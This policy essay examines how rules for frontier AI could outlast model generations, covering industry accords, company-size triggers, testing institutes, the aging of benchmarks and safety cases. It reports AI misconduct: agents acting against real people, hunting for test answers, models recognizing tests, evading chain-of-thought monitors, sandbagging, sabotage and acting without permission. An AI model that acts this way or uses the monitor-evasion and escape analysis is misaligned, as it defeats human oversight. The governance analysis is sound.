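| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Inflection | yes | yes | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | one chapter | yes |
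| Nvidia | no | no | no | yes |
| Others | none | 8 | 16 | none |

Three of the seven companies that signed in 2023 did not sign again in 2026, 38 months later, but that count exaggerates the change. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the others agreed the Accord. Both companies are also still on the EU list. Only Inflection clearly stopped competing at the frontier. Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, though what remained of the company still signed in Seoul two months later.

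Signing also reflects politics. Stan relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the Accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him gather support. Meta had refused to sign the EU code in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration was at that time accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta was a large developer on both occasions, so its signature is better evidence of its relations with the two governments than of its place in the industry. The hosts also chose whom to invite, and neither White House list includes a Chinese company.

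The EU list has changed most among small firms. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, and by September 2026 there were 21, not counting xAI. Accexible, a small firm that the European Commission still listed in April 2026, was off the list by September, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM were still on it.

The companies' commitments have moved toward Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. In 2023 the companies promised to test systems before release and develop ways of marking AI-generated content, along with some company-wide measures such as protection against insider threats. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the 2026 duties, nearly all of which concern how a company runs itself. Each signatory should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. No compute threshold determines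 when these duties apply. But the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and its coverage is vague. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that it is presented as representing companies that deploy frontier models, a far larger group than those that train them.

### Newcomers at the frontier

A list of who built the leading models depends less on politics:

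- **2023:** OpenAI with GPT-4.
- **2024:** Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI again with o1. Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 belonged to the same generation as Claude 3.
- **2025:** OpenAI with GPT-5, and xAI, whose Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, according to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.
- **2026:** OpenAI with the successors to GPT-5, and Anthropic with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

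In May 2023 the White House invited Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, four companies it considered at the forefront of AI. In 2026 two were still producing leading models, and the other two remained large developers. Over the same period, the lead on Epoch's index changed more than a dozen times. Ball and Ramakrishnan were right that established companies last much longer than their models.

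New companies arrived faster than their forecast might suggest. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and Grok 3 came out 19 months later. The UK government described the 16 companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". DeepSeek had not signed, and eight months later it released a reasoning model that used the same approach as o1. By 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba, which had not signed in Seoul either, were also publishing open-weight models only months behind the frontier. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined by February 2025, so the list could grow, but only if companies volunteered.

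A treaty that named the companies it covered would therefore have missed an important one within a year. A size threshold would automatically cover any newcomer that was big enough. It would also still apply after a merger. For example, xAI has since become part of Musk's SpaceX, which would meet any size threshold that xAI had met.

### Whether newcomers would have met the trigger

xAI would probably have met the $1 billion spending trigger in 2024, when it put more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in its first Colossus cluster. Even at $10,000 each, less than such chips usually sold for, they would have cost $1 billion. The answer could depend on the accounting, though. If the law spread the cost of chips over five years of use, a $1 billion purchase would add only $200 million a year. A revenue trigger would have caught xAI's AI business later, because a new developer can spend billions before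 it has many customers.

Chinese developers of open-weight models are a harder case. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, used at 40% of that speed, the training would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost $8 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The final training run is only a small part of a research budget, but even a budget fifty times as large would be only $400 million. These companies also give their models away, so their revenue may be low relative to their models' capabilities. Alibaba would meet a revenue threshold because of its other businesses.

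Outsiders would struggle to check the figures. Alibaba publishes audited accounts because its shares trade on stock exchanges, but group accounts need not separate AI research from other spending. DeepSeek is private and does not have to publish audited accounts. Foreign regulators would need Beijing's help to see internal records, and for years Beijing kept American regulators from inspecting the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. It allowed inspections in 2022, after a US law put those companies at risk of removal from American exchanges.

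*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration system for models that would depend less on a developer's home government. Any company that wanted to deploy an advanced model in a country would have to register it there and tell the government in confidence how large it was, what data it was trained on, and what the company knew about its risks. Business customers would face penalties for using unregistered models, so foreign developers would have to register to sell there. Hadfield's initial threshold was just above the size of GPT-4, and she expected it to change. Registration would not affect a company that used its models only at home. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, she notes, so its government has some record of who offers them, though not necessarily of how much those companies spend.

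### California's combined test

Under California's SB 53, a developer that meets the 10^26 FLOP threshold has some basic duties, and one that also meets the $500 million revenue test has stricter ones. The revenue test exempts small laboratories from the stricter duties, and the compute threshold excludes big companies that don't build frontier models.

This combination keeps the number of companies small even as the number of models grows. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company with ten of those models would still be one company to supervise. New York and Illinois have copied the design, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives also uses it.

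But a company can avoid the stricter duties by failing either test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of the required compute, so that model would not bring its developer under the law however much the company earned. A laboratory that relied on investors' money could train a model far above 10^26 and still avoid the stricter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could require only one of two conditions. It might cover any company that had trained a model above 10^26 or spent $1 billion a year on AI research. That would cover the investor-funded laboratory, and it would cover DeepSeek if someone could prove that the company spent enough.

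### Inflation, subsidiaries and state laboratories

Dollar figures also go out of date, but slowly. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, but growth in AI spending matters more. A company whose spending grew 1.9-fold a year, as hardware costs at the leading AI supercomputers have, would go from a tenth of the trigger to the full amount in about three and a half years. Training compute grows faster, so a developer would go from a tenth of a compute threshold to the full amount in about a year and a half. The spending figure would therefore need raising less often, and if nobody raised it, the extra companies it covered would still be spending a lot on AI.

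A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. They also think evasion would be obvious among so few companies. SB 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. These remedies work less well across borders, because a court in one country may not be able to get the accounts of a subsidiary in another. They also would not have covered Inflection, whose staff moved to Microsoft openly. For partnerships, a law would have to specify which company had spent the money. Amazon, for example, built the New Carlisle data center that Anthropic uses.

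Government projects could escape a test based on money, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its budget may be secret. Some developers are already state-backed, such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed in Seoul and is a research center funded by Abu Dhabi's government. To cover government laboratories, a treaty would have to place duties directly on governments, which may resist them more strongly than rules for private companies.

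### Dangerous models from small developers

A company too small for any of these tests might still produce a dangerous model. Maldonado lists several cheap ways to derive one from a larger model, including distillation and pruning, which removes parts of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risks. Restricting who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt it would work without close cooperation between states. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but still want special rules for the largest developers because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

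Maldonado proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and update the definition regularly. The definition could cover models from small developers as well as large ones. But a small developer with no duty to report might not tell officials that its model existed.

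## Testing institutions and the benchmarks they use

To define frontier models by their dangerous abilities, as Maldonado proposes, CAISI would need tests that measure those abilities. Tests go out of date faster than almost anything else in AI. If testing institutions last longer than their tests, an international rule could avoid that problem by naming the institutions and letting them choose the tests.

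### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Four well-known benchmarks lost much of their value, or began to, within about a year and a half of their release.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract visual puzzles | below 10% (March 2025) | above 80% (February 2026) |
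| ARC-AGI-3, on its standard software | unfamiliar games without instructions | below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing faults in real software | released August 2024 | OpenAI dropped it (February 2026) |

Models largely mastered the first two. FrontierMath also contained errors in 42% of its problems, and Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026. The first and last scores therefore come from different versions of the problem set, but that many errors can't explain a score as low as 5%.

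OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so about a sixth of all its problems were defective. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which made other scores too high.

ARC-AGI-3 has a different weakness, which is that a model's score depends on the software used to run it. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "saturates" this benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured that figure using software with memory features that OpenAI designed. On the standard software that the foundation uses to compare companies, the model scored 62.7% on the same day. A treaty that named this benchmark would also have to name the software.

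Regulators should stop using faulty tests, which never measured what people thought they did, but they have reason to keep tests that the best models have mastered. Although these tests can no longer rank the best models, they can still show when a weaker developer's model reaches a level that worried governments a year earlier.

### The institutions since 2023

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security and crime. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had over 100 technical staff by October 2026.

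The American body has changed its name more often. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, and became CAISI in June 2025. The British institute AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is apparently CAISI under a third name, which would fit the White House's preference for "super intelligence" over "AI". Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's new platform will grade models on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers.

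METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It became independent that December. As a private body, it depends on donors and on developers' cooperation.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI. Governments agreed in 2024 to link their institutes in an international network, which dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025. Its members compare testing methods, but the network can't require a company to hand over a model.

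China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 and links existing Chinese institutions. In June 2025, its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

The British and American institutes have both outlasted several model generations, although their governments have renamed them and changed their priorities. But they have existed for only three years, and the standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write, so it is too early to say whether they would outlast a negotiation.

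### How AISI replaced its cyber tests

AISI's work on hacking shows how an institution can continue while its tests become outdated. Its staff began in 2023 by questioning models in chat. They then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, and later to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps.

| Test | What the model had to do | Results |
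|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | exploit isolated weaknesses | no model succeeded before April 2025; Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | take over a weakly defended company network in 32 steps | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version in 6 of 10 by May |
| Cooling Tower | attack a network with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview failed in April 2026; the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts by May |
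| Zero Energy | take control of the research section of a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 by December 2026 |

AISI staff first had to notice that a test was becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in a set of shorter tasks on every attempt. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit let staff compare new models with old ones, but it understated what the new ones could do.

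AISI then pointed out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its existing ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. It warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and said it would build defended ones.

Zero Energy was one of the harder ranges that followed. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). It simulates a company with separate networks for its offices, management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for attacks. Earlier ranges had contained planted weaknesses, but here the model had to find its own way in. The model began without login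 details and had to recover a scrambled form of the research network's administrator password.

AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. The range still showed a large difference between models, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But only time and cost separated the two models that succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

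A perfect score on this range doesn't mean the models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and staff had disabled one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which the range didn't include. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation and test models from one starting point outside the network and one inside it.

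AISI kept its partnership with the NCSC and its ability to test models without their safeguards through all these changes, and it didn't need a new law to replace a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the result with the one on The Last Ones eight months earlier, so the institute could explain what had changed between the two tests. If a treaty had named The Last Ones in April, by December it would have required a test that was too easy for the best models.

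The institute has had to change its procedures too. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people, far outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how staff design them. The Zero Energy runs took place with no internet connection.

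### Access that companies and governments can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would require legislation. They cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI's access to the companies' models had looked stable for years, but a foreign government was able to interrupt it with a request.

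AISI got its access back after 17 days, about a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead, so a slightly longer interruption could have made a pre-release test pointless. The interruption had a political cause, and no change in the technology had made AISI's work less relevant.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. American companies face a less predictable process. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the American advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases using criteria it has not specified.

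Open-weight models are an exception, since testers can download them without permission. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months. But testers usually get open-weight models only after publication, when it is too late to stop their spread.

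### When the tests stop measuring the risk

A testing institution can keep its staff and its access and still produce results that mean little. METR warned readers that its measurements failed for values above 16 hours, and it later added longer tasks. A less careful institution might have kept publishing numbers without a warning, and those numbers would have satisfied a treaty that required only "testing by a recognized institute."

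Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of runs, and more runs would reduce the random error in that estimate without moving it closer to 10%.

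This matters less when a model is trying its best, as the Astra models apparently were on Zero Energy. A model could fail on purpose, but it can't fake a successful break-in on a well-designed range, so success is good evidence that it has a dangerous ability, while failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Success may still be poor evidence of how often the model would succeed. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

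The agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for the test's answers, which showed another weakness of benchmarks. If they had found the answers and nobody had noticed, OpenAI could have recorded cheating as skill. Testers need to see what a model did as well as its final score.

Testing institutions are therefore a durable target for rules, but their durability doesn't guarantee that their test results are meaningful. Someone outside the institution has to check periodically that its tests are still relevant to the risk.

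### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, that these evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was still in training. They could test whether the model had reached an agreed level of danger, and if it had, further checks would follow.

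Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies would help with the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because they could examine models the company never meant to release. The company would also find it harder to choose which version of a model outsiders saw. But the evaluators would use the same imperfect tests as everyone else. American law does not require companies to admit them, and a company that did could still ask them to leave.

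Chinese law doesn't provide for outside evaluators who stay inside a laboratory either. Zhao says regulators there can inspect training data and algorithms, and companies may have to pass security assessments before offering a chatbot to the public. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But this framework is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory.

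ARI proposes making something similar compulsory in the United States. Federal examiners would monitor each large developer continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do with the biggest banks, and separate teams would test its models. ARI expects the number of examinations to become a bigger constraint than expertise. Accredited private firms could eventually help, but the government would always carry out some of the examinations so that it could still judge the firms' work.

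### What states could agree and what testers should decide

An international agreement could oblige each state to make its large developers give a recognized institute access to their most capable models, including those used only internally. Each state would also promise not to obstruct another state's institute without giving reasons. The agreement would have to specify whether testers get a version without safeguards, which AISI needed to get its results on Zero Energy.

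It could also settle when testing happens. A single test before release would have missed the newer version of Mythos Preview, whose results improved within weeks of AISI's first report. States could require another test whenever a developer substantially changed a model or gave it new tools. The first test would have to come before the developer began using the model widely internally, to catch dangers during development.

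Reports would need a common format. A report that a model "failed" is of little use to another government unless it gives the model version, the number of attempts, the token limit and any setup errors. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running tests, so they could base the format on that.

With comparable reports, states could recognize one another's results and spare companies from repeating every test. The White House's request in September that American agencies see new models before British agencies did suggests how hard this would be. Institutes also keep some tests secret to prevent developers from training on them, so a foreign government might have to trust a result without seeing the questions. A developer could also seek out the most lenient institute. To discourage that, the agreement could let other members repeat a sample of each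 institute's tests.

ARI would let accredited firms check whether a developer has followed its published safety plan, but it would never let the government delegate the judgment of whether the plan is good enough. States could similarly accept each other's findings of fact while deciding for themselves what is safe enough.

Testers should continue to set the tasks, token limits and pass marks. If a treaty had fixed AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for every cyber test, inspectors would have used about a thirtieth of the 73.1 million that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its median run on Zero Energy, and would probably have missed the model's ability to complete it. The parties could instead require each institute to publish a yearly review of its tests, including which ones it had retired and why.

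### The American and Chinese plan to exchange methods

In November 2026, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This modest form of cooperation would not require them to show each other a model. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

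The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting on 19 November produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement did not cover the testing exchange, which was still only something one government had said it expected.

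Even an exchange of methods would need people on both sides who run tests. If China's association still did no testing of its own, American officials would have to deal with Chinese regulators or with the association's individual member institutions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says he thinks the planned channel for reporting AI incidents would probably need dedicated technical staff too, who could work within the existing safety institutions. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on.

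## Safety-case duties and lists of severe risks

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to use takes an argument as well as test results, and a safety case is that argument in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organized, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write safety cases. An international rule could require AI developers to produce one for each new model and each new use. Because the duty would stay the same as the evidence changed, it could in principle outlast many model generations.

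### How a safety case works

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new AI agent for programming. The top claim of its safety case might be that the engineers can use this version inside the company for the next six months without the agent breaking into anyone else's computers. The company would divide that claim into smaller ones it can test.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What makes it lapse |
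|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the skill to break into a defended network | It fails on simulated networks | A stronger version, new tools or more inference compute |
| It very rarely tries | Its behavior on simulated programming tasks | Retraining, or signs that it recognizes tests |
| The isolated computing environment contains it | Staff and other models try to get out and fail | A change to the environment, or a real escape |
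| Monitors catch an attempt in time to stop it | Staff plant fake attempts and count how many the monitors flag | The monitors start to miss more than an agreed share |

If the agent clearly lacks the skill, the company hardly needs the other claims. Once the agent has the skill, the case depends on how the other three combine. Say the engineers give the agent a million tasks a year and it attempts a break-in on one in 100,000, which makes ten attempts. If the monitors miss one attempt in 20 and the isolation fails one time in ten, the company should expect

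10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.05

break-ins a year, or one every 20 years. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. An agent that can fool the monitors may also be good at escaping, and if every attempt the monitors missed also got out, there would be a break-in every two years.

The attempt rate is also hard to establish. If testers see no attempts in n tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so they would need about 300,000 tasks without an attempt to show a rate below one in 100,000. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal programming tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if testers had seen no attempts in that many tasks, they could only have shown a rate below about one in 18,000. Astra did draw flags for serious misbehavior, about half as many as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

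OpenAI has already had to replace evidence in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company faced the same question before and after the pause but needed new evidence to answer it.

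Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, even when the newer version is generally more capable. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. OpenAI's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

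### Evidence that gets weaker as models improve

The simplest safety-case arguments, that a model is too weak to cause harm, go out of date fastest. For example, a safety case based on models' early failures at AISI's expert hacking tasks would no longer have held by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at most of them. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. For hacking at least, the company had largely stopped relying on its models' lack of skill.

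Developers can rely more on monitoring instead. A monitor can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering, for signs that it intends to cheat or escape. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

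These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely overall than Sol to break security rules. Monitoring may therefore still catch ordinary misbehavior, but it gives much less assurance about a model trying to avoid detection, which is the case that matters most for loss of control.

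Design choices could weaken this evidence further. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next piece of text, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in writing. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

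Containment has to keep improving too, because a stronger model may escape an environment that held its predecessor. A duty to produce a safety case can stay in place through all these changes, but developers may not always find new evidence to replace the old. If they can't, the duty becomes a ban on that model or use. Regulators would want that result, but it would also give companies and governments a strong reason to weaken the duty.

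### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The proposed duty would begin before a model's release, unlike many existing legal duties.

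The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures these documents would cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and stop any run that exceeded set limits. They would use versions of the model from earlier in training to look for holes in the model's isolated environment, and keep records that agents can't alter. Automated graders of a model's answers would not see its chain of thought. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that pleased the grader, and the monitors would lose useful evidence.

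Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. But all the reviewers would be employees, and some would be responsible for the run they were judging. OpenAI would address this by making those managers accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, but an outside reviewer would be a stronger check.

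The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company also said frontier training should happen without live internet access. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry, doubted the September plan would be enough but thought fully implementing it would put the industry far ahead of its existing practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a document called a safety case meets the standards of older industries.

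OpenAI's leaders went further on 1 December. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested setting these limits mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

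perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower.

This proposal ties a durable duty to a trigger that is not durable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore overlook a model like o1, as compute thresholds did. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

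### Companies that changed their own duties

Since 2023, leading developers have published frameworks that link dangerous abilities to precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. A company can change its framework at any time. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its commitments. ARI had a reason to stress these failures because it was promoting its own federal plan, but at least one of them is clear.

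In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The danger was still there, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of what its competitors might do, not because the pledge was technically out of date.

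Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. It could evidently still slow down without a pledge, but outsiders could no longer count on it to do so. A shared duty would remove some of the pressure Anthropic described. Altman and Brockman likewise say that common standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. States also face this problem. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

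OpenAI's revisions in 2026 had more to do with technology. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and that 16 months later, after the Hugging Face attack, it was rewriting the entire framework because the rules were outdated. OpenAI's systems had outgrown its precautions, so it made the precautions stricter.

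ARI proposes federal standards that the regulator would revise on a fixed cycle, without ever reducing the level of safety they provide. Developers could use different technical methods if safety research improved. Unless Congress renewed it, the plan would expire after nine years, about twice as long as it took to develop the international standard on AI risk management. A treaty could also prohibit reductions in safety, but a state might refuse to sign if it expected to be unable to loosen a rule later.

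### What stays on the lists of severe risks

A safety case must address particular dangers, so a rule that requires one also needs a list of risks. Governments and companies have written several such lists since 2023. Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models of most concern partly by their ability to find and exploit software flaws, evade human control, or help non-experts make weapons. A few days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's risk categories, and Maldonado summarizes those in the EU code of practice.

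The last column of the table relies on a less official source. The specific dangers come from AFP's preview of the November talks, published in *The Straits Times*. US and Chinese officials spoke in general terms about incidents, risks and benefits, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported only that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks".

| Risk | US order, Oct. 2023 | Bletchley, Nov. 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU code, July 2025 | AFP on US–China talks, Nov. 2026 |
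|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | yes | biotechnology | yes | yes | biological |
| Cyberattack | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | yes | no | under research | yes | no |
| Persuasion or manipulation | no | disinformation | moved elsewhere | yes | no |
| Automated AI research | no | no | yes | not separate | no |
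| Military use | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Mass surveillance | no | no | no | no | yes |

Biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control appear in some form in all five lists, which span three years in which developers replaced their models several times. The lists were often based on one another, so they are weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be. Still, nothing that happened in those years was a reason to drop any of the three risks, and the Hugging Face attack fell under two of them.

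The categories at the edges changed more, but not always because of technology. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, when it decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion does not easily meet the last condition because propaganda usually works gradually. Three months later, the EU included harmful manipulation in its code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the EU and California rules, covers the systemic risks in the AI Act, so OpenAI again covers manipulation, this time to comply with the law.

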